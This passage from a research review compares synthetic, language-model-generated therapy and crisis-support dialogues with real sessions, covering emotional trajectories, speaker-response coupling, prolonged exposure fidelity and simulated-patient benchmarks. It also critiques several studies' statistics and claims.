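The largest difference was in how much arousal varied over a whole dialogue, which was more in the real sessions, with an effect size (r) of 0.84. An r of 0 means no difference, and a value this high would mean that nearly every real session varied more than nearly every synthetic one. The averages suggest a smaller difference, at 0.116 for real sessions and 0.104 for synthetic ones. For counselors alone, the averages were slightly further apart (0.115 and 0.100), but r was only 0.41. Whole dialogues have more words than one speaker's half, so their scores are steadier,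 which could raise r somewhat, but the 0.84 needs checking.

Real counselors also varied more in valence (r = 0.42), while synthetic counselors used more pleasant words overall (r = 0.36). The results for clients were weaker, with real clients varying significantly more in arousal in only six of the ten comparisons. Synthetic clients varied more in valence on average, but the difference was significant in only one comparison. In all ten comparisons, synthetic clients returned to their usual valence faster after a shift (r = 0.40), which was the clearest difference between real and synthetic clients.

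Wang and colleagues found that real speakers varied more in arousal and real counselors varied more in valence, but synthetic clients reacted at least as quickly as real ones and then recovered faster. They conclude that real sessions have greater emotional variability. *CBT-Audio* (2026), a study of how well models judge distress from therapy recordings, cites the work as showing that synthetic CBT lacks the variability and reactivity of real sessions, which is a broader claim than the figures support.

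The researchers also tested whether sessions follow similar emotional curves by correlating pairs of them. For clients' valence, the average correlation was 0.014 between a real and a synthetic session, 0.015 between two real sessions, and 0.215 between two synthetic ones. The researchers present the first figure as a failure to imitate real clients, but real sessions were no more similar to each other. The correlation between synthetic sessions is still low, but it suggests that synthetic clients share an emotional course that real clients don't.

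Public YouTube videos may not be typical of therapy, since people choose which sessions to publish. The researchers' search terms included "CBT role play," so some of the 76 sessions may be demonstrations with an actor as the client. They checked that each video came from a credible source, but that doesn't rule out staged sessions. The clients were also unusually willing, with 91% showing a positive attitude to the session, and 84% were women.

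### Turning messages into a distress curve

Gong and colleagues used a larger and more varied set of conversations. They compared ESConv, the English peer-support chats, with AnnoMI's acted sessions, PsyDial's conversations between real counselors and rewritten clients, and four published synthetic datasets. Two of the four are CACTUS and SimPsyDial, described earlier. The third, PsychEval, is a Chinese dataset in which GPT-5 wrote courses of six to ten sessions based on published clinical cases. A chain of cooperating agents generated the fourth, PsyChain.

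The researchers also generated 2,050 English crisis conversations with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either one model wrote the whole conversation, or separate models played the client and the counselor. The researchers first set no topic or length (the uncontrolled versions), then varied both (the controlled versions).

GPT-5.6 Luna read each message and chose one of 38 emotions for it. This approach came from Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EMPATH*, an earlier study of crisis conversations by much the same team. A dictionary gives each emotion a valence, this time from 0 to 1, and the client's distress is the opposite:

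distress = 1 − valence

If guilt has an invented valence of 0.2, a client whose message expresses guilt has a distress score of 0.8. The client counts as recovered when distress is 0.33 or below, which includes messages of hope and gratitude but not neutral ones. To average conversations of different lengths, software converts each client's scores into a curve with 20 evenly spaced points.

The method classifies whole messages, so it can handle negation, as in "I'm not happy." But it assigns only one emotion to each message, and people often express several at once.

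### Similar endings, different routes

The table shows how many conversations ended with a positive message from the client, and how often the client's sentiment changed between positive, neutral and negative from one message to the next. Gong and colleagues sorted all the distress curves into five groups by shape, and the fourth column gives the most common group in each dataset. The last column gives the average distance between two conversations' curves, so a low number means the conversations follow similar courses.

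| Dataset | Ends positive | Sentiment changes | Most common course | Diversity of courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv (real) | 67.3% | 39% | Early resolution, 30% | 1.08 |
| AnnoMI (role-played) | 27.7% | 41% | Persistent moderate distress, 64% | 0.93 |
| PsyDial (semi-real) | 56.9% | 34% | Steady easing from high distress, 27% | 0.96 |
| CACTUS | 78.2% | 21% | Late recovery, 34% | 0.91 |
| SimPsyDial | 84.2% | 33% | Late recovery, 29% | 1.01 |
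| PsychEval | 48.0% | 51% | Persistent moderate distress, 56% | 0.84 |
| PsyChain | 88.2% | 22% | Steady easing from high distress, 57% | 0.66 |
| New, one model, uncontrolled | 48.3% | 14% | Unresolved high distress, 45% | 0.71 |
| New, one model, controlled | 60.8% | 24% | Steady easing from high distress, 45% | 0.81 |
| New, two models, uncontrolled | 7.2% | 6% | Unresolved high distress, 93% | 0.58 |
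| New, two models, controlled | 19.5% | 12% | Unresolved high distress, 78% | 0.73 |

The faults of synthetic clients differ between datasets. Clients in PsyChain and SimPsyDial feel better at the end more often than people in ESConv do, while clients in the uncontrolled two-model conversations almost never feel better. In 57% of those uncontrolled conversations, the client's sentiment never changed.

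Many of these differences come from the prompts. The prompt for the new two-model conversations told the client to be skeptical of suggestions, to avoid jumping to solutions and to stay with the emotion. The models did so for dozens of messages, often without reaching a stopping point, and the client sometimes drifted into the counselor's role. SimPsyDial's counselor was instructed to ask for a summary of improvements near the end. PsychEval's prompt required changeable emotions, some resistance and one or two changes of subject, and its clients change sentiment more often than those in any other dataset. Its low rate of positive endings is not necessarily a fault, because its clients are meant to improve over several sessions.

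The course of emotion over a conversation varied less in every comparison dataset than in ESConv. SimPsyDial came closest, perhaps because each of its 1,000 clients was based on a different real forum post. Generating more conversations with the same method would not necessarily add variety. The uncontrolled new conversations had a fairly wide range of emotion labels, but their distress curves were among the most alike.

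The most common emotion labels also differed. They were neutral (17%), gratitude (10%) and hope (8%) for ESConv's help-seekers, and self-doubt (14%), fear (10%) and anxiety (8%) for synthetic clients. Real people spend part of a conversation on ordinary remarks, while synthetic clients keep returning to the problem.

In ESConv, clients first reached the recovered range about 56% of the way through the conversation, and 53% of their messages after that were in it. Gong and colleagues describe this as relief that accumulates through the conversation, but about half of the total fall in distress comes in the last fifth of the messages. Some of that late drop may be politeness, because people thank their supporter before leaving, and the method counts a message labeled as gratitude, such as "thanks for your time", as recovery even if the client feels no better.

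In both the controlled one-model conversations and ESConv, the first change from negative to positive comes after roughly 40% of the client's messages. The researchers report that recovery comes later in the one-model conversations, typically at the client's 16th message compared with the sixth in ESConv, but those conversations are almost three times as long.

### Measuring whether a reply matters

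A distress curve can look realistic even if the client ignores the counselor. To test for this, Gong and colleagues examined groups of three messages: one from the client, the counselor's reply, and the client's next message. They asked how much the reply adds to a prediction of the client's next state when the current state is already known. The standard measure is conditional mutual information:

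I(X_t ; Y_t+1 | Y_t)

Here Y_t is the client's current distress (low, medium or high), Y_t+1 is the distress in the next message, and X_t describes the counselor's reply. The researchers calculated the measure once with X_t as the type of reply, such as a question or a suggestion, and once with X_t as the emotion in the reply. They call the results strategy coupling and emotion coupling. The full formula is a sum over every combination of reply, current state and next state:

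I = Σ p(x, y, y′) × log₂ [ p(y′ | x, y) ÷ p(y′ | y) ]

The fraction compares two predictions of the next state y′. The numerator uses both the reply x and the current state y, and the denominator uses only the current state. If the reply doesn't change the prediction, the two are equal, so the logarithm and the total are both 0.

The next table contains 100 invented cases. In each, the client writes a message showing high distress, and the counselor answers with a question or reassurance.

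| Part of conversation | Counselor's reply | Client's distress stays high | Client's distress falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | Question | 36 | 4 |
| First half | Reassurance | 9 | 1 |
| Second half | Question | 3 | 7 |
| Second half | Reassurance | 12 | 28 |

If we ignore the halves at first, distress falls after 11 of the 50 questions (22%) and 29 of the 50 reassurances (58%), so reassurance seems to work much better. Information is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Before learning the counselor's reply, a reader has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether this client's distress will fall. Afterward, the reader has 0.87 bits on average. The conditional mutual information is the difference, 0.10 bits.

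Distress falls after either reply 10% of the time in the first half and 70% of the time in the second, so the choice of reply makes no difference within either half. Reassurance only looked effective because this counselor uses it late, when the client is improving anyway.

Synthetic dialogues are especially likely to make speakers appear to respond to each other when they don't, because a prompt may set out stages for the conversation. For example, it may tell the counselor to explore first and encourage later, and the client to start upset and end hopeful. The counselor's encouragement would then coincide with the client's hope even if neither speaker affected the other.

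To correct for this, Gong and colleagues divided each conversation into fifths and, within each fifth, randomly swapped the counselor labels among cases with the same current distress. They recalculated the measure over many such shuffles. Any coupling that remains after shuffling comes from the shared timetable or from chance, so they subtracted its average from the original figure. For the invented cases, shuffling within each half would leave about 0.10 bits, and the corrected coupling would be about zero.

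The correction can also remove some real responsiveness. A good counselor may wait to make suggestions until the client is ready, which often happens at a similar point in many conversations. Even a high corrected figure doesn't prove that the reply caused the change. The counselor may have chosen reassurance after noticing an improvement that a three-level distress scale is too coarse to show.

### How responsive the speakers are

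The table gives the corrected figures in bits, along with who wrote each side of the conversation.

| Dataset | Client | Counselor | Strategy coupling | Emotion coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Person | Person | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| AnnoMI | Actor | Actor | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| PsyDial | Model | Person, edited by a model | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| CACTUS | Same model | Same model | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| PsychEval | Same model | Same model | 0.034 | 0.008 |
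| SimPsyDial | Separate model | Separate model | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| PsyChain | Chain of agents | Chain of agents | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| New, one model, uncontrolled | Same model | Same model | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| New, one model, controlled | Same model | Same model | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| New, two models, uncontrolled | Separate model | Separate model | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| New, two models, controlled | Separate model | Separate model | 0.004 | 0.002 |

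Even in ESConv, knowing the counselor's type of reply only slightly reduces uncertainty about the client's next state. Emotion coupling is significantly weaker in all eight synthetic datasets than in ESConv, and strategy coupling is significantly weaker in all except CACTUS and PsychEval.

Gong and colleagues argue that the high strategy coupling in CACTUS and PsychEval does not reflect real responsiveness. A single model wrote both speakers from a session plan, so it could write a question to fit an answer that was already planned. This explanation is plausible, and the earlier invented example of a scripted client who remembers two convenient phone calls from her sister illustrates it. But a single model also wrote two of the new datasets, and their strategy coupling is low. The detailed treatment plans in CACTUS and PsychEval therefore probably matter more than the use of a single model.

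This argument also makes the measure harder to interpret. If a low score shows that the speakers don't respond to each other, and a high score may only show that one model planned both sides, then no score can show that a scripted dialogue is responsive. Strategy coupling is most informative for conversations between separate speakers, where a high score is less likely to come from joint planning. PsyDial has a similar problem, because its emotion coupling matches ESConv's, but GPT-4o wrote each client message with access to the counselor's later replies.

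AnnoMI is the strongest reason not to treat low strategy coupling as a sure sign that a model wrote the text. People acted both sides of its conversations, yet its coupling is lower than that of the controlled one-model conversations. AnnoMI's counselors aim to motivate change more than to relieve distress, so a good reply may leave the client's distress unchanged. Many client messages are also brief acknowledgments, such as "right" or "okay," which show little emotion.

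Steady distress also lowers the measure, because when a client's state almost never changes, the current state already predicts the next one and the counselor's reply can add little to the prediction. This must account for some of the very low coupling in the uncontrolled two-model conversations, where the client's sentiment changed from one message to the next only 6% of the time. It can't be the whole explanation, because SimPsyDial's clients changed sentiment nearly as often as ESConv's, and PsychEval's did so more often, but both datasets had much weaker emotion coupling than ESConv. Dividing each figure by the uncertainty that remains about the client's next state once the current one is known would make the datasets easier to compare.

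### Asking the model for better dynamics

Many of the differences followed from the prompts, so Gong and colleagues tested whether better instructions would remove them. For each feature they wanted to improve, they had GPT-4o write 100 conversations with the original one-model prompt and 100 with an added instruction.

The recovery instruction was that clients should not improve just because the conversation was progressing. Relief should build over several messages and some of it should last, but the client did not have to feel better by the end. Another instruction, meant to increase coupling, was that the client's next emotional state should depend on the emotional quality of the counselor's last message. A warm and well-judged reply might slightly reduce distress, while a detached or formulaic one might not.

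The researchers later repeated the experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each cell in the table gives the result with the original prompt, then with the added instruction.

| Measure | ESConv | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends positive | 67.3% | 53% → 58% | 70% → 71% | 64% → 71% | 44% → 51% |
| Point of first recovery (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.56 | 0.26 → 0.38 | 0.59 → 0.43 | 0.42 → 0.44 | 0.52 → 0.49 |
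| Share of improvement in the last fifth | 0.50 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.64 → 0.51 | 0.62 → 0.52 |
| Messages still recovered after first recovery | 53.4% | 40.7% → 46.4% | 16.8% → 19.7% | 19.6% → 27.7% | 24.0% → 27.1% |
| Conversations in the most common group | 30% | 42% → 36% | 72% → 60% | 56% → 51% | 51% → 50% |
| Strategy coupling (bits) | 0.039 | 0.007 → 0.013 | 0.010 → 0.009 | 0.009 → 0.012 | 0.011 → 0.008 |
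| Emotion coupling (bits) | 0.019 | 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.005 → 0.002 | 0.009 → 0.008 |

With GPT-4o, all four measures of recovery moved closer to ESConv's values. Clients recovered later, and more of them stayed recovered. Coupling barely improved. Strategy coupling rose from 0.007 to 0.013 bits, which is a third of ESConv's figure, and emotion coupling remained close to zero.

The newer models were not consistently more realistic. With the original prompt, 81% of the improvement in GPT-6.1 Sol's conversations came in the last fifth, and its clients relapsed soon after their first positive message. The instruction spread the improvement more evenly for all three newer models, but it moved GPT-6.1 Sol's first recovery from slightly too late to clearly too early. None of the three came much closer to ESConv in coupling, which fell in four of the six comparisons. With only 100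 conversations per prompt, small changes could be due to chance.

A further instruction was meant to make clients feel better immediately after a helpful reply. It had no effect on the average change in distress per reply, which stayed at −0.009 with GPT-4o, compared with −0.041 in ESConv. Part of that gap is due to conversation length, because the prompt specified 60 to 80 messages, while an ESConv chat has about 30, so the same total relief would be spread over more than twice as many replies. After adjusting for length, the synthetic clients still improved only about half as much as those in ESConv, rather than less than a quarter as much.

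Gong and colleagues conclude that prompts can control the overall shape of a conversation but not how each message depends on the one before. Their experiment supports this only for the kind of prompt they used, which scheduled the conversation by message number, with exploration until message 60 and a gradual closing after that. They kept this schedule when they added the new instructions, so the model had to follow it and react freely at the same time. The coupling instruction also concerned the counselor's emotional tone and did not mention types of reply, so it was an indirect way to raise strategy coupling.

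The experiment also used one model to write both speakers' turns. Nobody has reported whether the same instruction works better when a separate model writes the client's turns and is given only what the counselor has written so far. The researchers suggest training models on emotional trajectories, or generating the client's next state explicitly from the counselor's reply, but have not tested either approach.

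### One reference dataset

ESConv was the only dataset of real human conversations in the comparison, so any peculiarity of ESConv could look like a fault in the synthetic dialogues. It contains fairly short English conversations in which trained crowd-workers give peer support, while most of the synthetic datasets imitate professional counseling. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

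In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) selected ESConv's conversations to be examples of effective support. They removed conversations that the help-seeker had not finished, and their criteria for a high-quality conversation included a fall of at least one point in the help-seeker's self-rated emotional intensity. ESConv's 67.3% of positive endings is therefore probably higher than the rate in ordinary peer support, so a synthetic dataset that matched it would still overstate how often such conversations end positively.

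A second group of real conversations partly supports the findings about trajectories. In *EMPATH*, Gong and colleagues studied 2,478 conversations about grief between Black texters and volunteers at Crisis Text Line, an American text-message service. After the researchers removed neutral openings, 90.9% began negatively and 70.9% ended positively, much as in ESConv. The conversations followed five types of trajectory, each making up 19% to 22% of the total. Synthetic crisis conversations were far less evenly spread. When two models took turns, 64% remained in unresolved high distress, partly because of how the software ended them.

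Synthetic texters also went directly from a negative message to a positive one less often (10.3% of the time, compared with 14.9% for real texters). However, the model that labeled the emotions was given the previous five messages of a real conversation and the previous ten of a synthetic one. More context makes the labels change less often. For real texters, the emotion changed in 84.2% of pairs of consecutive messages when the model was given each message alone, and in 63.9% when it was also given earlier ones. The longer context could therefore have made synthetic texters' emotions appear to change less than they did.

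Both references are in English, and neither consists of therapy. The best evidence from another language comes from Qi and Inaba, who compared how much clients write at each stage of a conversation. They divided every dialogue into five equal parts and measured the length of the client's messages relative to that dialogue's average. In KokoroChat's Japanese role-plays, clients start with short messages, write more as they explain themselves, then write less while the counselor summarizes and makes suggestions. Clients in AnnoMI follow a similar pattern, but most synthetic clients write their longest messages first and gradually shorten them.

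This result only requires counting text, so it doesn't depend on ESConv or a model's judgment of emotion. Using labels from Gemini, Qi and Inaba also found that synthetic clients express positive emotions and ask for advice more often than human clients, which makes them seem too cooperative. Experts who assessed a simulated client for *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) also called it overly agreeable, as well as shallow and too grammatical.

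KokoroChat is still role-play, and the Japanese clients were played by counselors who knew how a session should go. No study has compared how emotion changes in synthetic dialogues and in real therapy in a language other than English.

### Labels from a model and translated text

A language model assigned every emotion label in the ten-dataset comparison. To check the labels, Gong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash label 705 client messages from ESConv. The models agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa between 0.62 and 0.68), and their distress scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.85. But models can make the same mistakes. The check covered only English messages written by humans, so it doesn't show that the labels are equally good for synthetic or translated ones.

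The earlier *EMPATH* study did include human labels for 493 messages. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model than GPT-5.6 Luna, chose the same emotion as the human annotators 37% of the time. It chose the same sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) 84% of the time, compared with 58% for random guessing. Most of its errors therefore confused similar emotions, such as hopelessness and worthlessness, and would have little effect on a distress curve.

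Some errors would matter more. One texter, writing in African American Language, said they felt alone and that perhaps only their son understood they were hurting. Llama labeled the message hopeful because it mentioned the son's understanding. Gong and colleagues think such cases were too rare to change the overall results, but warn that labels for messages in this variety of English are likely to be unreliable.

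Help-seekers in ESConv rated the intensity of their own emotion before and after each conversation. Comparing those ratings with the distress curves could be another check, because it would show whether a client whose last message sounds grateful actually felt better.

Translation is another source of error. GPT-5.4 mini translated the Chinese conversations into English before GPT-5.6 Luna labeled them. If this blurred emotional distinctions, Chinese clients would appear less responsive than they are. Translation cannot explain the main result, because the new conversations were in English from the start and have some of the weakest coupling. It matters more for ranking the datasets. SimPsyDial's emotion coupling of 0.004 is lower than CACTUS's 0.009, but only SimPsyDial was translated, so the difference may be weak evidence that two Chinese-speaking models respond to each other less than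 one English-speaking model appears to respond to itself.

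## Whether synthetic sessions follow clinical practice

A simulated client can react believably to a therapist who delivers the treatment wrongly. Treatment fidelity, or how closely a therapist follows the steps a therapy prescribes, therefore needs a separate check. Prolonged exposure therapy for trauma suits this check because a reader can look for its steps in a transcript.

### The steps of prolonged exposure

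The central exercise is imaginal exposure. The client closes their eyes and describes the traumatic memory aloud in the present tense, usually for 30 to 45 minutes. About every five minutes, the therapist asks for a rating on the Subjective Units of Distress Scale (SUDS), which usually runs from 0 to 100. Distress tends to rise as the client enters the memory and to fall with time and repetition. Clinicians call this fall habituation.

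BN, Mattioli and colleagues (2025), in *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?*, compared synthetic sessions of this treatment with real ones. They describe a checklist of 11 questions about the therapist:

- **Before the exercise:** Did the therapist explain its purpose, give instructions and prepare the client for that day's exposure? Did the therapist introduce "hotspots," the most distressing moments of the memory, and help the client identify them?
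- **During the exercise:** Did the therapist ask for closed eyes and the present tense, collect distress ratings, encourage the client suitably and ask about thoughts and feelings where appropriate? Did the exposure last long enough?
- **After the exercise:** Did the therapist discuss the experience with the client, a stage called processing?

Many mistakes in this treatment are mistakes of timing. Suppose a man is recounting a fire in his apartment. "I'm on the stairs and I can't see the door," he says. "My hands hurt. I never changed the battery in that alarm. I think I've been punishing myself for it ever since." The therapist answers, "That's a really powerful insight."

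The reply is kind, and the insight may be correct, but the praise encourages the man to keep judging himself from years later instead of reliving the moment on the stairs. If he goes on to discuss his guilt, the exposure ends before his distress has had time to fall. A therapist following the protocol might say, "You're doing well. Stay on the stairs. What's happening now?" and return to the guilt during processing. Both replies are warm, so the wrong one could easily score higher on empathy.

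### A dataset of 3,000 trauma conversations

The synthetic sessions in the comparison came from *Thousand Voices of Trauma*, a dataset by much the same team. BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2025) invented 500 cases and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write six conversations for each, 3,000 in all. The six conversations cover preparation for the exposure, the exposure itself, distress ratings, encouragement, thoughts and feelings, and processing.

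Software chose each client's age, background, symptoms, type of trauma and session topic. It chose the trauma and the topic independently, so a client whose trauma is a natural disaster may have a session about trauma at work. The developers defend such pairs by arguing that real clients often discuss related troubles. However, imaginal exposure requires one specific memory, and a mismatched profile doesn't specify which one the model should use.

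The published prompts contain the client's profile but none of the earlier conversations, so nothing in them ensures that the therapist later discusses the same memory the client recounted during exposure. One prompt also makes the mistake in the fire example more likely, because it covers thoughts and feelings "during and after" the exposure and calls for "empathetic and insightful responses" that connect those feelings to the client's wider recovery. Such responses are part of the treatment once the exposure is over, but they interrupt the exposure if the therapist gives them while it is still going on.

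The developers chose Claude after comparing sample conversations from several models. The samples use a profile of a 44-year-old man with post-traumatic stress disorder after a home invasion. Claude's therapist explains the purpose of the exposure, tells the man how long it will take, and asks him to close his eyes and describe the event as if it were happening now. Llama 4's client recalls a car crash, and GPT-4o's remembers burning rubber and the sound of folding metal. The developers criticize Llama 4 for skipping the explanation and GPT-4o for poetic language, but do not mention that both clients seem to describe the wrong trauma.

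Seven therapists with 6 to 30 years of experience then evaluated two complete Claude sessions. Four found the client's account very detailed and three somewhat detailed. They were less positive about the therapy. Three rated the sessions "not appropriate" and four "somewhat appropriate," and their ratings of the therapist's skill ranged from novice to competent. They also disliked repeated interventions such as "take a deep breath."

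The developers write in their abstract that clinical experts validated the dataset's therapeutic fidelity, but the ratings support only the claim that the clients' stories were detailed and engaging. No therapist rated the sessions higher than "somewhat appropriate," and the therapists rated only two sessions, a tiny sample of the dataset.

The developers also tested whether models can follow a client's distress across the six conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each conversation from 1 (calm) to 10 (extreme distress), and the developers scored eight other models by how closely their ratings matched Claude's. Claude had also written the conversations, from prompts that asked for struggle and distress during exposure, so the expected rise and fall in its ratings is little evidence about real therapy. A model that judged distress more accurately than Claude would lose points because its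 ratings would differ from Claude's.

### Turn-taking and length

BN, Mattioli and colleagues compared 200 synthetic conversations with 200 real sessions, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes. The last row of the table comes from dividing their published averages.

| Measure | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker changes per turn | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Average words per turn | 68.7 | 22.9 |
| Standard deviation of words per turn | 135.9 | 18.5 |
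| Client's words per therapist word | 2.1 | 3.7 |

The way BN and colleagues prepared the transcripts almost guarantees the result in the first row, which they present as evidence that synthetic dialogues reproduce the structure of real ones. They merged consecutive lines by the same speaker, so every turn after the first is a change of speaker. A conversation with 100 turns therefore has 99 changes, or 0.99 per turn, and one with 50 turns has 0.98. If they calculated the measure this way, the small difference suggests that the real sessions had about twice as many turns as the synthetic ones.

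It also suggests that the synthetic sessions were far too short for the treatment. Fifty turns of 23 words would take less than ten minutes to speak, but the exposure alone should last at least 30 minutes.

The difference in turn length is more informative. Synthetic clients average about 37 words per turn, compared with about 94 for real clients. Merging lines made the real turns somewhat longer, but probably doesn't account for a gap this large. Real clients sometimes speak at length while recounting a memory, which explains why their turns vary so much. The researchers attribute the short synthetic turns to limits on how much text a model can handle. For the therapist, the prompts are a simpler explanation, because every prompt specifies "very short" replies. But the prompts instruct the client to speak elaborately, and its turns are still much shorter than a real client's.

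BN and colleagues also trained a model to tell real sessions from synthetic ones. Turn length and its variability together accounted for 34% of the model's decisions, while speaker changes accounted for only 1.9%. The researchers describe turn-taking as the most influential feature, which contradicts their table.

In the version published in November 2025, BN and colleagues instead emphasize that real and synthetic sessions have similar readability scores (88.1 and 89.2). Readability formulas mostly measure word and sentence length, so these scores don't show whether the therapist followed the treatment, and neither does the synthetic sessions' slightly richer vocabulary. In the researchers' example, a real client keeps saying "freaked out," while the model would switch between "felt anxious" and "grew very distressed." Repeating the same phrase may be more faithful to the client's memory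 than varying it.

### Five lapses

The researchers also read synthetic dialogues by hand and marked departures from the protocol, and a licensed psychotherapist reviewed their annotations. They published five examples. In one, the therapist takes over telling the client's story, and in another, the therapist lets the client avoid the memory. In two more, the therapist reflects or intervenes too early, as in the example of the fire. In the fifth, the therapist mishandles the distress ratings.

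The examples show that these faults occur in fluent dialogues, but not how often they occur. The researchers did not count the faults or look for them in the real sessions, where some therapists presumably also intervene too early. They also did not report totals for the 11-item checklist, which would have compared treatment fidelity most directly.

BN and colleagues argue that automatic scores and readers without clinical training would usually miss such lapses. This is plausible, but they did not test it by showing the passages to other readers or by giving an LLM judge the checklist.

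### What the significance tests show

The researchers also devised ten measures of the treatment's main elements, such as how well the therapist handles avoidance, and calculated them from the language of the sessions. They compared the two groups with the Mann-Whitney test. This test takes every possible pair of one real and one synthetic session and counts the pairs in which the real session scores higher, with a tie counting as half. The count is called U:

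- If every synthetic session scores higher, U = 0.
- If the groups don't differ, U is about half the number of pairs.
- If every real session scores higher, U = the number of real sessions × the number of synthetic sessions.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if both groups came from the same distribution. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the groups differ.

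The table gives the published results. The third column shows U divided by 2,500, the largest value in the paper, on the assumption that U counts in the same direction as in the researchers' turn-length results.

| Measure | U | Pairs in which the real session scored higher | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance reduction | 2,480 | 99% | below 0.001 |
| Emotional engagement | 2,450 | 98% | below 0.001 |
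| Emotion intensity | 2,390 | 96% | below 0.001 |
| Coherence of the trauma narrative | 2,310 | 92% | below 0.001 |
| Exposure guidance | 2,210 | 88% | below 0.001 |
| Cognitive restructuring | 2,120 | 85% | below 0.001 |
| Avoidance handling | 1,980 | 79% | below 0.001 |
| SUDS progression | 1,500 | 60% | 0.073 |
| Emotional habituation | 1,350 | 54% | 0.102 |
| Narrative development | 1,210 | 48% | 0.251 |

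Real and synthetic sessions clearly differ on the seven measures with small p-values, but BN and colleagues misinterpret these p-values as "strong alignment with real data." They also treat the other three measures as weaknesses of the synthetic data, although these are the only ones without a clear difference.

A large p-value doesn't show that two groups are equivalent either, because the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. To show that synthetic distress ratings change as real ones do, the researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter clinically, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. In the preprint's abstract, they name distress monitoring as something synthetic sessions fail to reproduce. The clinician's example supports that criticism, but the result for SUDS progression neither confirms nor refutes it.

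The sample size is also unclear. With 200 sessions in each group, U could reach 40,000, and a value near 20,000 would mean no difference. The published values never exceed 2,500, the maximum for two groups of 50. The test of the number of turns confirms groups of 50, because its U is 1,250, half that maximum, and its p-value is exactly 1. The researchers don't explain what happened to the other 150 sessions in each group.

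Two of the p-values in the table don't fit groups of 50. A U of 1,350 would normally give a p-value of about 0.49, not 0.102, and a U of 1,210 would give about 0.78, not 0.251. Only a very large number of tied scores could explain the differences, so the table may contain errors.

These problems don't undermine the differences in turn length or the clinician's five examples. The tests also suggest that real and synthetic sessions differ on most of the ten treatment measures. It is less certain that the synthetic sessions are clinically worse, because the researchers don't report checking the measures against clinicians' ratings, and longer sessions may score higher on some measures just by containing more text. The comparison does not support the claim in *Thousand Voices of Trauma* that it showed "strong structural and emotional alignment."

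### Whether simulated patients seem depressed

A therapist can follow every step with a patient who is nothing like a real one. *PSI-Bench* is a set of automatic measures for simulated patients with depression. Its developers compared simulated patients with people in five respects:

- **Progress through the story:** whether each message repeats a problem, begins to reflect on it, or shows a new understanding. A further category covers filler, such as "okay."
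- **Emotional tone:** whether each message is positive, negative or neutral.
- **Variety of vocabulary:** how many words a patient uses before repeating many of them.
- **Length:** the number of words per message and per sentence.
- **Language associated with depression:** words such as "always" and "never," words of hopelessness, and hesitations.

A language model labeled the progress and tone of each message, and software calculated the rest.

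The developers tested seven language models with two existing methods for simulating patients. Patient-Ψ gives the model a structured account of the patient's beliefs, emotions and behavior. In Roleplay-doh, experts comment on a simulated patient, and software turns their comments into rules for the simulated patient to follow. Another language model played the counselor in all 14 combinations.

People wrote an average of 18 words per message, while the averages for the simulated patients ranged from 64 to 319. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of people were still repeating the problem. Most simulated patients had begun to reflect by about the third turn and were writing more positive messages by the fourth. At any point, between 30% and 50% of people's messages were neutral, but simulated patients wrote almost no neutral messages after the opening.

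The simulated patients showed signs of depression in more of their messages than people did, but the signs were less dense because the messages were so long. A measure that only checked whether each message contained a sign of depression would have made the simulated patients look more depressed than the people.

Larger models did not reliably score higher. Llama 3.1 8B with Patient-Ψ had the highest overall score, 61.8 out of 100, and the much larger gpt-oss-120b with Roleplay-doh had the lowest, 33.3. The developers suspect that more capable models write patients who are too coherent and self-aware. Long messages also directly lower the score for length and spread out the signs of depression, so a simple instruction to write briefly might improve both.

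The human conversations in the comparison were acted or came from crowd-workers rather than patients in therapy, so a simulator that matched them perfectly could still differ from a clinic's patients. To check the scores, the developers asked 20 mental health professionals which of two simulated conversations was more like a real patient's. The majority agreed with the benchmark in 92% of comparisons. This is encouraging, but the conversations came from only 12 patient profiles, and the developers compared only simulators at least four places apart in the ranking. The professionals agreed with one another only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.43).

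In their comments, they described the less realistic patients as too polished and too quick to propose solutions, with distress that formed a "coherent story." The more convincing ones hesitated, corrected themselves and used simpler words.

### Whether safety training is the cause

PSI-Bench states that safety training limits a model's ability to imitate depressed speech. It takes this claim from the paper on Eeyore, a model trained to simulate depression, and does not test it. A direct test would compare versions of one model before and after safety training, with the rest of its training unchanged.

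Their findings only partly fit the claim. Training that discourages hopeless or disturbing text could explain why simulated patients cheer up so quickly. It less obviously explains the patients' long sentences and rich vocabulary, which could come from training models to give thorough answers.

Safety training does not prevent models from portraying lasting distress. In Gong and colleagues' crisis conversations between two models, most clients stayed distressed to the end. Safety training may have a stronger effect on particular subjects, such as suicidal thoughts, which the models tested by Sakai and colleagues almost never chose.

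### Comparing human and ChatGPT-written counseling

*Psy-Insight* presents a collection of counseling sessions from textbooks and blogs, and reports two comparisons by five experts and ten psychology students. The raters compared its Chinese sessions with similar ChatGPT-written ones from SMILE, and its English sessions with human peer-support chats from ESConv. The table shows how often each side won. The figures appear to be percentages, with ties making up the rest.

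| Quality | Psy-Insight won against SMILE | SMILE won | Psy-Insight won against ESConv | ESConv won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | 57 | 17 | 55 | 21 |
| Helpfulness | 52 | 24 | 44 | 28 |
| Comfort | 46 | 34 | 56 | 27 |
| Explainability | 42 | 30 | 45 | 29 |
| Overall | 51 | 25 | 50 | 32 |

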